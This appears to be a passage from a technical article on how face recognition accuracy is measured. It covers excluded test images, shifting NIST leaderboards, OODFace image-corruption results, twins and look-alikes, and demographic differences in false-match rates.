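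### Photographs that never enter the test

Testers who leave out photographs in which the software finds no face also leave those failures out of the error rate. If d is the share of genuine pairs in which the software misses at least one face, the error rate that travellers experience is

FNMR_total = d + (1 − d) · FNMR_detected

Suppose a test has 1,000 genuine pairs, 50 of which include a profile view. The detector misses the face in 20 of those 50, and the network wrongly rejects another five. All the other pairs match correctly. Excluding the pairs with undetected faces gives an FNMR of 5/980, or 0.5%. Counting them as errors gives 2.5%, and raises the error rate within the profile pairs from 17% to 50%. Detectors tend to fail on the same turned and covered faces that embedding networks do, so excluding undetected faces hides failures where they are most likely.

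Difficult images can also be excluded before anyone runs a test. LFW contains only faces found by the Viola-Jones detector, an early automatic face detector that worked best on roughly frontal faces, so it has few steep profile views. Test sets can also include images that they should have excluded. Wu and colleagues note that a widely distributed copy of CPLFW includes pictures that don't show a face at all, which count against algorithms that could not get them right.

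The effect of such omissions on published error rates depends on the detector and is hard to generalize. Dai and colleagues measured how much the choice of photographs can matter even when none are omitted. They built a test from WebFace42M with four photographs of each of 150,000 people, for networks that had not trained on those people. At an FMR of one in a million, one network had an FNMR of 18.52% with four random photographs per person, but 0.85%, about 22 times lower, with the first four in each person's folder. The threshold hardly changed. The first photographs were more alike, so the test contained fewer difficult genuine pairs. Some of the later photographs may also show the wrong person, in which case part of the gap is label error.

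### Do rankings agree across tests?

Test scores are too flattering, and the ranking of the algorithms also depends on the test. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had risen sharply on NIST's 1:N leaderboard. A month earlier, IDEMIA had announced first place in every mugshot search. Two earlier rounds show that the leader can vary by measure. The leaders for 2023 come from Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, and those for January 2024 come from a later Biometric Update article.

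| Search | Leader, 2023 | Leader, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots, gallery of 12 million | IDEMIA | NEC |
| Mugshots, gallery of 1.6 million | SenseTime | SenseTime |
| Profile view against mugshots | CloudWalk | CloudWalk |
| Border photo against visa portraits | CloudWalk | CloudWalk |
| Kiosk photo against visa portraits | CloudWalk | NEC |
| Border photos 10 or more years apart | CloudWalk | NEC |
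| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | NEC | NEC |

NIST calls a search without a score threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". An algorithm that usually ranks the right person first, but with scores that vary a lot from search to search, will do well at investigation and badly at identification.

A stricter threshold can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Dai and colleagues compared their network with a public one on DigiFace-1M, a set of about 100,000 computer-generated people. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the public network was slightly better, with an FNMR of 10.4% against 11.5%. At one in 100 million, it was clearly worse, at 72.0% against 63.3%. Testing on people a network saw in training also distorts comparisons. On MS1MV3, at an FMR of one in a million, the public network made 3.2 times as many errors as theirs, but only 1.5 times as many after they removed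 those people.

A high rank on one NIST measure is still decent evidence of an algorithm's general quality. Biometric Update reported that in the March 2026 round of NIST's 1:1 evaluation, an algorithm from the American company ROC placed fourth on mugshots and 14th when one photograph showed a head turned by 45 degrees or more, a modest drop among more than 350 algorithms. NEC's 2025 algorithm came first in three 1:N categories and second in the other five. However, a buyer who needs to recognise faces in profile should look at the profile results.

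Even perfect agreement between rankings would not rule out a failure that all algorithms share, because a ranking shows only relative accuracy. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, 233 of the 503 algorithms in one set of NIST results were more than 99% accurate when comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photo. None reached 99% when comparing an unposed photograph with a kiosk photo, though one still ranked first on that test.

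### The case for standard sets

Researchers have good reasons to keep using standard sets. LFW is free and quick to run, and everyone tests on the same 6,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues could compare six training methods fairly because they could rerun all of them on public data. Outsiders can't do this with private tests, but public datasets can also become unavailable. The official site for WebFace42M has lapsed, so nobody can get a new copy there to check Dai and colleagues' audit.

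Standard tests also tracked real progress. When Zhou and colleagues increased the number of people in their training data from 4,000 to 16,000, accuracy on LFW rose steadily, so the test could measure improvement while there was still room for it. According to Machine Design, 0.2% of searches failed in NIST's 2018 1:N test. NEC's 0.07% in 2025 suggests that progress continued, although the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. Ignoring these tests because of their faults would have led to badly underestimating the technology. NIST has also made its evaluation harder over time, for example by adding searches with photographs from airport immigration lanes and kiosks to its 1:N tests (NIST, 2021).

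Researchers can also build harder tests from standard sets. MLFW adds artificial masks to the photographs in CALFW, and the average accuracy of Wu and colleagues' six methods falls from 96% to 90%. Because the people are the same and only the masks are new, the masks are fairly clearly the cause of the drop. OODFace extends this approach to many more image conditions by distorting photographs from LFW and other standard sets.

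## Failures tied to image conditions

A poor photograph can cause a system to fail at detection, alignment or embedding. Fog, low contrast and heavy noise obscure the pattern of eyes, nose and mouth that a detector relies on, while a turned head hides some of the landmarks needed for alignment. Kim, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *SapiensID* that recognition networks learn from tightly cropped faces in a standard position and perform poorly when alignment fails.

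A face that passes both steps may still lack the detail the embedding network needs. Enlarging a face 20 pixels wide to the network's input size adds pixels but no information. Blur removes fine detail, noise adds detail unrelated to the person, and the network encodes a scarf along with the face.

Deng and colleagues point out that developers train detectors on dark, blurred and covered faces, but train recognition networks on recognisable ones, because someone has to be able to identify each face. The detector therefore passes on kinds of faces that the recognition network has had little training on.

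### OODFace: thirty conditions at five severities

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured many of these effects by altering photographs from standard test sets. "OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The study applied 30 conditions in nine categories, each at five severities, which gives 150 altered versions of a test set.

| Category | Conditions |
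|---|---|
| Lighting and weather | Brightness, contrast, saturation, fog, snow |
| Sensor | Defocus blur, colour shift, pixelation |
| Movement | Motion blur, zoom blur, facial distortion |
| Data and processing | Gaussian, impulse, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise; JPEG compression |
| Occlusion | Random occlusion, frost, spatter |
| Age | Younger, older |
| Facial expression | Mouth closed, mouth open, eyes closed, eyes open |
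| Head pose | Turned left, turned right |
| Accessories and makeup | Fringe and glasses, makeup |

The first five categories are "common corruptions", which simple image processing can produce. The other four are "appearance variations", which the team made with image generators that edit the face itself. The team tested 19 open networks and three commercial services, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, on LFW and two other datasets.

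For a network with accuracy Acc_(c,s) under corruption c at severity s, the average corrupted accuracy over the set C of 20 corruptions is

Acc_cor = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s Acc_(c,s)

and the relative corruption error is the share of the clean accuracy that the network loses:

RCE = (Acc_clean − Acc_cor) / Acc_clean

Applying the same formulas to the ten appearance variations gives the relative variation error. TopoFR, a 2024 network, scores 99.78% on clean LFW pairs and averages 92.49% under corruption, so its RCE is 7.3%. Its error rate rises about 34-fold, from 0.22% to 7.51%. Half the pairs are genuine, so guessing scores 50%, and an RCE near 50% means a network does no better than guessing.

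Kang and colleagues aligned the photographs before corrupting them, so the open networks received well-placed crops and their scores measure only the embedding step. The next table gives TopoFR's accuracy on LFW at each severity, and the accuracy of FaceNet, a 2015 network, at the highest severity.

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | FaceNet at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
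| Random occlusion | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 88.3% |
| Motion blur | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 89.7% | 81.5% | 91.8% |
| Low contrast | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Fog | 99.5% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 76.7% | 82.6% |
| Defocus blur | 99.5% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 74.7% | 62.5% | 84.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.4% | 96.7% | 86.5% | 69.9% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 95.6% | 79.0% | 65.1% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 61.8% |
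| Average of all 20 | 99.3% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 88.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

FaceNet and TopoFR fail under different image conditions, but a buyer would not see this from their averages at severity 5, which are the same. When contrast is very low, FaceNet does no better than guessing, while TopoFR still gets three in four pairs right. Under defocus blur, FaceNet is 22 points better.

Several of the drops are steep. TopoFR loses two points over the first four severities of low contrast and another 21 at the fifth. The 19 networks score between 60% and 85% under the strongest defocus blur, although Kang and colleagues describe the effect of sensor problems, including defocus blur, as negligible for most networks. Their description is accurate for colour shift.

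Noise does the most harm overall, but some identity information survives it. Cleaning the pictures with three programs that restore damaged faces raised average accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise by 18 to 22 points. These programs have no information about who the person is, so the noisy pictures must have contained usable information that the networks had failed to extract. The same programs lowered accuracy under other conditions. One of them, DiffBIR, lowered it by more than ten points on low-contrast pictures, and all three reduced the average accuracy of AdaFace, the most robust network in the test.

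### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

A network that does badly on the clean photographs in LFW will probably do badly in fog too. Across the 19 networks Kang and colleagues tested, the correlation between clean accuracy and average corrupted accuracy is about 0.77, and it is still about 0.6 without SphereFace and the original CosFace, the two least accurate on clean photographs. Kang and colleagues conclude that robustness to corruption is unrelated to clean accuracy, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

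Clean accuracy is much less useful for choosing among good networks. TopoFR beats ArcFace by 0.28 points on clean LFW, or about 17 pairs, but ArcFace beats TopoFR by an average of 2.7 points under corruption and by 23 points under the strongest Gaussian noise. AdaFace ranks first on both clean and corrupted images, although its published corrupted average of 95.2% doesn't match the 96.8% average of its results at the five severity levels.

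For appearance variations, the paper reports that robustness depends strongly on clean accuracy, and here the correlation is about 0.98. The damage is also smaller, with a relative error of about 4% at most. (The published averages are slightly too high, because they include the clean score as an eleventh condition. AdaFace's should be 97.2% rather than 97.5%.)

At the mildest severity, however, AdaFace scores between 96.79% and 96.86% for all eight edits of age, expression and pose, about three points below its clean score. The other networks show nearly the same drop, as do two of the commercial services on average. This uniformity is odd, because closing a mouth slightly should not reduce accuracy as much as turning a head. Glasses and makeup, which the team added with different software, barely lower AdaFace's score. The most likely explanation is that the software used to edit age, expression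 and pose spoils the same 3% or so of the pairs whatever it changes. If so, most of the measured loss comes from the software rather than from ageing, expression or pose.

### Commercial services often find no face

The commercial services ran their own face detectors on the corrupted images and often detected no face. This table shows the share of LFW pairs each service rejected for this reason, averaged over the five severity levels. The last column shows Tencent's accuracy on the pairs it accepted.

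| Corruption | Aliyun rejected | iFLYTEK rejected | Tencent rejected | Tencent accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Defocus blur | 9.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 96.8% |
| Fog | 44.3% | 7.4% | 17.1% | 97.6% |
| Random occlusion | 39.9% | 29.5% | 40.4% | 98.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.0% | 71.8% | 48.9% | 95.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100% | 99.0% | 86.0% | 66.6% |

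The 48.9% is an average over all five severities of Gaussian noise, although Kang and colleagues open their paper by presenting it as the effect of "light" noise on Tencent's service. The strongest noise is far from light, since the random changes to each pixel have a standard deviation of 38% of the range from black to white. TopoFR's 82.2%, which they quote alongside it, is also an average over the five severities, and the network scores 99.4% at the mildest. Kang and colleagues describe the 48.9% as a share of images, but they multiply it by the accuracy on pairs to get an overall score, so it must be a share of pairs. The share of single photographs in which Tencent's service found no face would then lie between 24% and 49%.

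Even with these corrections, the results show that occlusion makes these services fail mostly at detection, or at a quality check that refuses the picture at the same stage. With part of the face covered, Tencent's service failed to process two in five pairs but judged 98.8% of the others correctly. TopoFR, which received ready-made crops, averaged 98.1% under the same condition. A better embedding network would not help with the pairs that a service fails to process.

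The paper's overall accuracy figures for the services, which average 64% to 79%, count every rejected pair as an error. This is right for genuine pairs, but when no face is found in an impostor pair, the gate stays closed, as it should. The services are therefore less accurate for honest travellers, and safer against impostors, than these figures suggest. The team also chose the best threshold for each dataset within each vendor's usual range, which an operator cannot do.

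### How well synthetic corruptions stand in for real ones

Like MLFW's artificial masks, fog added to an existing photograph has the advantage of changing nothing else about the test. The method can also simulate conditions too rare to capture in real photographs.

To check that the results carry over to real photographs, Kang and colleagues compared synthetic ageing with AgeDB, a set of real photographs of people at different ages. Four networks scored 96.1% to 96.6% on the synthetic versions and 94.0% to 97.0% on the real ones. These scores are weak evidence that the results carry over. All eight real scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test had only about 200 pairs, few enough for chance alone to easily move a score by 1.5 points. The synthetic scores also include the three-point loss that the editing software probably caused.

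Head pose gives a clearer answer, and an unfavourable one. Turning heads to the left by software costs AdaFace 0.03 points more, averaged over all severities, than it does at the mildest severity. Real differences in pose cost the six training methods in Wu and colleagues' comparison about seven points. The synthetic turns are evidently too slight, or too unlike real ones, to stand in for profile views. (Testers can also search for pose failures with fully simulated faces, whose head angle they set exactly.)

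The corruption severities are not calibrated to real-world conditions either. The software sets blur in pixels, with a radius of 10 at severity 5. If the crops were 112 pixels wide, as is usual, that blur would spread each point of the face over a disc nearly a fifth as wide as the image. Nobody has measured how often a border camera produces anything similar. The paper's average weights every corruption and severity equally, which matches no particular camera. The printed settings for salt-and-pepper noise are almost certainly wrong, since they change at most 0.5% of pixels yet do more damage than impulse noise, a similar effect that changes up to 27%.

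Kang and colleagues say they kept the faces recognisable to people, but they report no test with human viewers. They did test four general-purpose AI models that accept images. GPT-4o-mini judged 98.98% of corrupted pairs correctly, which would suggest that the images still contained the information needed to recognise the faces. But all four models' scores are consistent with a test of only 98 pairs, and two of the models did little better than chance.

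OODFace is useful for comparing networks under the same image damage and for choosing which conditions to photograph next, but its percentages do not predict error rates at a real gate.

### Surveillance video

IJB-S avoids the problem of realism by using surveillance footage. Systems must match whole-body videos, often shot from a distance, to ordinary face photographs in a gallery. In their survey, Kim and colleagues report a rank-1 accuracy (the share of searches in which the right person comes first) of 62.0% with a gallery of 202 people and 48.4% with 10,202. By contrast, they cite a miss rate of 0.13% in a NIST search of 12.4 million faces photographed in far better conditions.

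The 38% failure rate with only 202 people in the gallery is more remarkable than the further fall of 13.6 points. That fall is also far smaller than it would be if all the videos were equally difficult. If each stranger in the gallery had the same independent chance of outscoring the right person in every search, that chance would have to be about one in 420 to produce a 62.0% success rate with 201 strangers. With 10,201 strangers, practically every search would then fail. Nearly half still succeed, so the failures must be concentrated in certain videos that are nearly useless with a gallery of any size, while other footage is good enough to pick a person out of ten thousand.

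Recognising people in surveillance video is even harder when the system must apply a match threshold. Deng and colleagues tested IJB-C video frames with strong motion blur. When they averaged the embeddings of all the frames in a video, the system failed to rank the right person first in 15.6% of searches. It missed 41.3% when it also had to limit false positives to 1% of searches for people outside the gallery. Giving less weight to frames that looked unrecognisable reduced these misses to 30.5%, so a few bad frames had been distorting the average.

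### Unrecognisable faces and false matches

Poor images usually cause false non-matches, but they can also cause false matches. Embeddings of faces in badly degraded photographs form their own cluster, so two such photographs of different people can receive a higher similarity score than two clear photographs of the same person.

These false matches also harm people whose photographs are fine, because the operator must raise the threshold to prevent them. The test by Deng and colleagues in which their system refused to match "unsure" pairs shows this effect on single images from IJB-C at four thresholds.

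| FMR that fixes the threshold | FNMR, ordinary system | FNMR with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4% | 18.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.8% | 38.2% |

The FNMR falls because refusing pairs removes enough false matches to allow a lower threshold. At an unchanged threshold, refusals could only increase the FNMR, since some of the refused pairs are genuine. The reduction in FNMR is small at an FMR of one in 1,000 and large at stricter settings, where a few high-scoring impostor pairs determine the threshold.

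Deng and colleagues found a similar cluster in networks with different designs, training rules and training data, and it contained largely the same pictures. The cluster appears early in training, even though most faces in the training data are recognisable. In an identification system, one unrecognisable photograph in the gallery would probably match many blurred search images, whoever they show. The researchers suggest excluding such photographs from galleries too.

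The team partly reversed the damage by subtracting from each embedding the component that points towards the cluster, and then averaging the images of each person. This lowered the FNMR from 11.4% to 6.4% at an FMR of one in 100,000, so some of the degraded embeddings still contained information about identity.

*Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports tests by NIST and others in which poor quality scores did not always predict a failed match. Rejecting photographs at the camera because of poor scores is therefore an imperfect safeguard.

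### Masks, turned heads and kiosks in NIST's tests

Face masks suddenly became common in 2020. That July, NIST published tests of pre-pandemic algorithms on pairs of photographs of the same person, with a mask digitally drawn on one photograph in each pair. The best algorithms failed to match about 5% of these pairs, compared with about 0.3% without masks, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50%. By December, NIST had found that some developers had reduced their errors on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten. This rapid improvement suggests that a lack of suitable training pictures had caused much of the failure.

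Ageing has also become a smaller problem. In 2018, NIST attributed the errors that remained on good portraits largely to long-term ageing and injury. In the October 2026 results given earlier, the best error rate for mugshots taken 12 or more years apart was practically the same as for mugshots in general, although the median algorithm still did somewhat worse on the pairs taken 12 or more years apart.

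Kiosk photographs remain difficult to match. In the same results, the best FNMR was about 12 times higher for a border photograph paired with a kiosk photograph than for two border photographs, even though the kiosk test allowed ten times as many false matches.

Progress on turned heads is harder to quantify. NIST's 2019 evaluation already included 200,000 side-view photographs, and in August 2026 Singal listed profile matching among the areas where vendors now compete. But vendors mostly publicise their ranks, and a buyer can't work out from a rank how many travellers would be stopped because their heads were turned. IDEMIA claims to have cut its errors on border images by more than 40%, but without the starting error rate, that could mean a fall from 5% to under 3% or from 0.5% to under 0.3%.

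A correct match can also score too low to be useful. In the 2018 tests, NIST found that for at least 10% of images, those with considerable ageing or poor quality, searches often found the right person but with a score no higher than a false positive's, so a human had to decide. An investigator with a list of candidates may never notice this problem, but an automatic gate with a strict threshold refuses the person.

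### When two conditions combine

Real photographs rarely have only one defect. A surveillance frame, for example, may be blurred, dark and small. The combined effect can be far worse than expected from the separate effects, even if nothing unusual happens inside the network.

Blur and a turned head can together cause many more false rejections than their separate rejection rates suggest, because the losses in score can add up. Suppose the scores of genuine pairs are normally distributed with a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the system rejects pairs that score below 0.40. Blur lowers the mean by 0.04, and so does a turned head. With either condition alone, the mean is 0.44 and the system rejects 2.3% of genuine pairs. With both, the mean falls to 0.40 and the system rejects half of them, compared with 4.5% if the two conditions caused rejections independently.

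This system would pass separate tests for blur and pose. Average scores would show whether the two together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the example, adding the separate effects predicts a combined average of 0.40. An average of 0.30 would point to an interaction, such as a landmark model that works on blurred images or turned heads but not on blurred images of turned heads.

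OODFace offers some evidence on combinations, although Kang and colleagues did not design it to test them. The two highest severities of its "fringe and glasses" condition apply both coverings. On LFW's news photographs, these added at most about three ArcFace errors per 100 pairs. On frames from YouTube videos, where ArcFace already made seven errors per 100 clean pairs, they added about eight. Poorer pictures leave more pairs close to the threshold, so the same covering pushes more of them across it.

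The team's mask experiments combine a disguise with image corruption. In them, a person wore a copy of someone else's face, made of paper, sandstone, paper pulp or silicone, in front of a moving camera. Eight networks all scored 100% on the clean frames. The table compares results for one silicone mask with those for ordinary faces on LFW, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Network | Ordinary faces, fog | Mask, fog | Ordinary faces, zoom blur | Mask, zoom blur |
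|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 93.3% | 59.6% | 97.7% | 67.7% |
| SphereFace | 86.1% | 77.5% | 96.6% | 75.4% |
| CosFace | 88.3% | 75.9% | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| ArcFace | 92.6% | 89.0% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| TopoFR | 93.0% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 94.9% |

When faces wear the mask, adding fog drops FaceNet from a perfect score to little better than guessing. Zoom blur lowers its score almost as much, though it barely affects FaceNet on ordinary faces. Combining the mask with fog doesn't hurt every network, since TopoFR handles masked faces in fog better than ordinary faces in fog.

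The test counts a frame as correct when a network matches it to the mask's identity rather than the wearer's, so a perfect score on clean images means the disguise worked. If fog prevents that match, the test counts an error, even though the failure would be good for security. The frames also all show the same mask on the same person, and they tend to fail together. With a paper mask under reduced contrast, for example, one network averages exactly 90% and two average exactly 80%, as they would if each scored 100% at most severities and 50% at the other one or two. Such a result can reveal a sharp failure on one mask, but not how often other faces would fail in the same way.

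Testing every combination of conditions would be a large job. OODFace's 30 conditions form 435 pairs, or 10,875 combinations when each condition has five severities. Software can generate all of these from the same 6,000 LFW image pairs, except contradictory ones such as a mouth both open and closed. Collecting enough real photographs for each combination would be impossible, so a tester has to choose which ones to test.

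## Failures tied to particular people and groups

A sharper camera and better light would prevent many of the failures in the previous section. Other failures recur for the same person even in good photographs, and a few people can account for many of a system's errors.

### The biometric menagerie

In 1998 George Doddington and colleagues classified people under four animal names in a study of speaker recognition, which identifies people by voice. Sheep are the majority, whom a system recognises easily. Goats are hard to recognise, so they cause false non-matches. Lambs are easy to imitate and wolves easily imitate others, so both cause false matches. A wolf may do this unintentionally. In face systems that use cosine similarity, someone who resembles many strangers is both a lamb and a wolf, because Anna's score against Ben is the same as Ben's against Anna.

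To check that goats exist, Doddington's team asked whether genuine scores differ between people by more than chance. One suitable method, the Kruskal–Wallis test, ranks all N genuine scores from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the n_k scores that belong to each person k. With R_k for that sum,

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) · Σ_k R_k² / n_k − 3(N + 1)

If everyone is equally easy to recognise, the scores mix evenly and H stays small. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have four scores each. Anna's are the four lowest, Ben's rank 5th, 7th, 9th and 12th, and Carla's take the remaining ranks. H is then 7.4. A value this large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, so Anna looks like a goat.

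Anna's low scores may be due to a poor photograph rather than her face. If all four scores come from comparisons with the same poor passport portrait, they will all be low, and a new portrait would solve the problem. To rule this out, a tester needs several enrolled photographs of each person.

Neil Yager and Ted Dunstone extended the menagerie in 2010 by using genuine and impostor scores together. They averaged each person's genuine scores and impostor scores separately, then picked out the people who fell in the top or bottom quarter on both averages.

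| | Low impostor scores | High impostor scores |
|---|---|---|
| High genuine scores | Dove | Chameleon |
| Low genuine scores | Phantom | Worm |

People classed as chameleons get high match scores against everyone, and phantoms get low scores even against their own photographs. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes worms, the worst case, as both hard to recognise and easy to imitate.

Yager and Dunstone's test for these types starts from the assumption that a person's two averages are unrelated. Each person then has a chance of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of landing in any one corner of the table, and the number of worms among n people follows a binomial distribution:

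P(w worms) = C(n, w) · (1/16)^w · (15/16)^(n−w)

Among 160 people, one would expect 10 worms by chance. A count of 20 or more would happen by chance about once in 400 tests, so it would be good evidence that low genuine scores and high impostor scores tend to occur in the same people. It would not show that the system misidentifies anyone, because a quarter of the people are always in the bottom quarter, even if the system never makes a mistake.

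The types matter most to a buyer if they persist across algorithms. Different software can help a person who is a goat for only one algorithm, but someone who is a goat for all of them needs another kind of check, such as a fingerprint. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) describes 12 tests on one collection of iris images, with different code sizes, encoders and safety settings. Who counted as a wolf, lamb, sheep or goat depended on the settings as well as the people. Iris codes work differently from face embeddings, so this is only indirect evidence that the types are unstable in face recognition too. But direct evidence from faces shows that the problem with twins persists across practically every accurate algorithm.

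### Twins and look-alikes

Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms in NIST's 1:1 evaluation on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of one in 10,000 among same-sex strangers in mugshots. The table gives the range for five of the most accurate algorithms, which at that threshold rejected only about 0.2% of genuine mugshot pairs.

| Impostor pair | FMR |
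|---|---|
| Same-sex strangers | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sex | 2.9–16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3–84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

The few identical twins whom these algorithms told apart had differently shaped faces or wore hats. Algorithms that were more accurate on mugshots were no better at telling twins apart. A few algorithms had low false match rates for identical twins, but they also failed to match two photographs of the same twin.

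Poor photography cannot explain this, because the pictures in the table are frontal portraits from the Twins Days festival in Ohio, typically with about 800 pixels between the eyes, compared with about 42 in the same study's border photographs. But most networks shrink the picture before they process it, which removes pores and fine skin texture, so the extra resolution does not help them. NIST suggests that these details might separate twins, and points to a patented algorithm from 2004 that used them to do so with only 120 pixels between the eyes.

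Raising the threshold enough to separate identical twins would also reject many genuine pairs, because twins score about as high as two mugshots of one person. Two photographs of one person taken on the same day score even higher, so same-day tests overstate how well algorithms tell twins apart. Phillips, Flynn and colleagues (2011), in *Distinguishing Identical Twins by Face Recognition*, therefore also tested photographs taken a year apart.

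About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, according to *Face Recognition*, a talk by the head of NIST's face tests (Grother, 2026). At an airport with 100,000 travellers a day, about 700 would be identical twins. Twins are a problem at a passport gate only if one carries the other's passport, but a police search can return the wrong twin whenever that twin is in the gallery. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, but warns that the rate is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

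Unrelated look-alikes are rarer for any one person, but a gallery of millions is likely to contain some. Different algorithms confuse some of the same pairs. Ricky Joshi and colleagues (2022) ran three face recognition systems on 32 pairs of unrelated people whom a photographer had picked for their likeness, and all three grouped the two people together in 16 of the pairs.

A false match between twins meets the earlier criteria of being sharp, repeatable and plausible in use, but it is less clear whether the photograph contains the information needed to avoid it. Grother lists twins and siblings among the few cases where people may still outperform algorithms, if the images are good enough.

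### False matches across demographic groups

The best-known result on demographic bias in this field concerns gender classification, not face recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software that labels faces as male or female, and found that it was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that such studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms". The association represents companies that sell the technology, but it is right on this point, because a network can misclassify a woman's gender and still correctly match two photographs of her.

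Recognition error rates also differ between demographic groups. In a 2019 study of 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government databases, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in East Asia and in East and West Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men, and the elderly and children had more than other adults. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other collections NIST used country of birth, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

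The differences persist in newer algorithms. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading vendors had changed but the gaps between groups remained. In his June talk, Grother gave figures for one algorithm from Innovatrics, with the threshold set for a nominal FMR of one in 33,000. The table shows how often it falsely matched two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. The last column applies the independence formula to a gallery of 1,000 such men.

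| Country of birth | FMR | Chance of a false match in a gallery of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 4% |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 24% |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 32% |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 46% |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 48% |

Even the Polish rate is above the nominal one, probably because men of the same age and country resemble each other more than the average impostor pair does. The effect of an error rate also depends on how the system is used, so the industry's reply that rates are low for every group is incomplete. One false match in 1,550 comparisons hardly matters at a passport gate, where an impostor gets one try with one passport, but the same rate can produce a false match in about half of searches.

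Age widens the gaps. For another algorithm with the same nominal FMR, Grother's charts show rates as high as one in 150, about 220 times the nominal rate, when both people are over 65 and of the same sex and country. In one example of a 1:N search with the threshold nominally set for an FPIR of one in 500, one in 16 searches for East Asian women returned a false match, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The groups with these high rates are failure regions as defined earlier.

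### How to summarise the gaps

NIST divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and now publishes several summary measures of the differences for each algorithm. If F_g is the FMR of group g and there are G groups, the arithmetic and geometric means are

A = (1/G) · Σ_g F_g

M = (Π_g F_g)^(1/G)

Applied to the five countries in the table above, NIST's formulas give quite different impressions of one algorithm.

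| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group against best | max F_g / min F_g | 15.5 |
| Worst group against geometric mean | max F_g / M | 2.3 |
| Worst group against arithmetic mean | max F_g / A | 1.6 |
| Average spread | (1/G) · Σ_g \|log₁₀(F_g / M)\| | 0.34 |

The spread of 0.34 means that a typical group's rate differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 10^0.34, or 2.2. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its worst-off group has only 1.6 times the average rate, even though the rate varies 15-fold across groups.

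Each measure has its own weakness. The ratio of worst to best depends heavily on the best group's error rate, which is hard to estimate because that group has few false matches. An algorithm can also improve this ratio by getting worse for the best group. The ratio to the arithmetic mean can never exceed the number of groups, because the worst rate is part of the sum. None of these ratios shows whether the worst group's error rate is tolerable in absolute terms. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners also found no single measure that reliably assesses demographic bias. ISO, the international standards body, now has rules for reporting group differences, but publishing every group's error rate would avoid much of the problem.

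### Who gets missed

False non-matches depend much more on photography than false matches do. NIST lists under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people and over-exposed pictures of fair-skinned people as causes. A camera left at one height photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above, which also lowers their scores. Height is not usually listed as a demographic factor, but average height differs between men and women and between countries, so errors caused by a badly mounted camera can look like bias in the algorithm.

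Algorithms miss some people because their faces have changed since enrolment. Grother describes searches of a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs with a 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI. Ten years after enrolment, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had enrolled as young teenagers. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. A better camera cannot solve this problem, so the remedy is to take a new enrolment photograph sooner.

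False non-matches and false matches have different causes, so fixing one may worsen the other. Lowering the match threshold would admit some of the people wrongly rejected at a badly lit gate, but it would also add false matches in the groups that already have the most.

### Why the rates differ

**Image exposure.** Cynthia Cook and colleagues (2019) provide good evidence for this explanation, in a study included in ISO/IEC's (2021) technical report on demographic effects. They photographed 363 volunteers with eleven commercial camera systems and compared the photographs with a single matching algorithm, so any difference between systems came from how they took the pictures. Volunteers with darker skin tended to have lower genuine scores, and measured skin reflectance predicted the scores better than race did. The effect varied greatly between systems and almost vanished with the most accurate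 one.

This result explains false non-matches well, but it cannot explain most of the gap in false matches, because NIST also finds that gap in high-quality portraits. Under-exposure might still add some false matches, as other kinds of severe degradation do.

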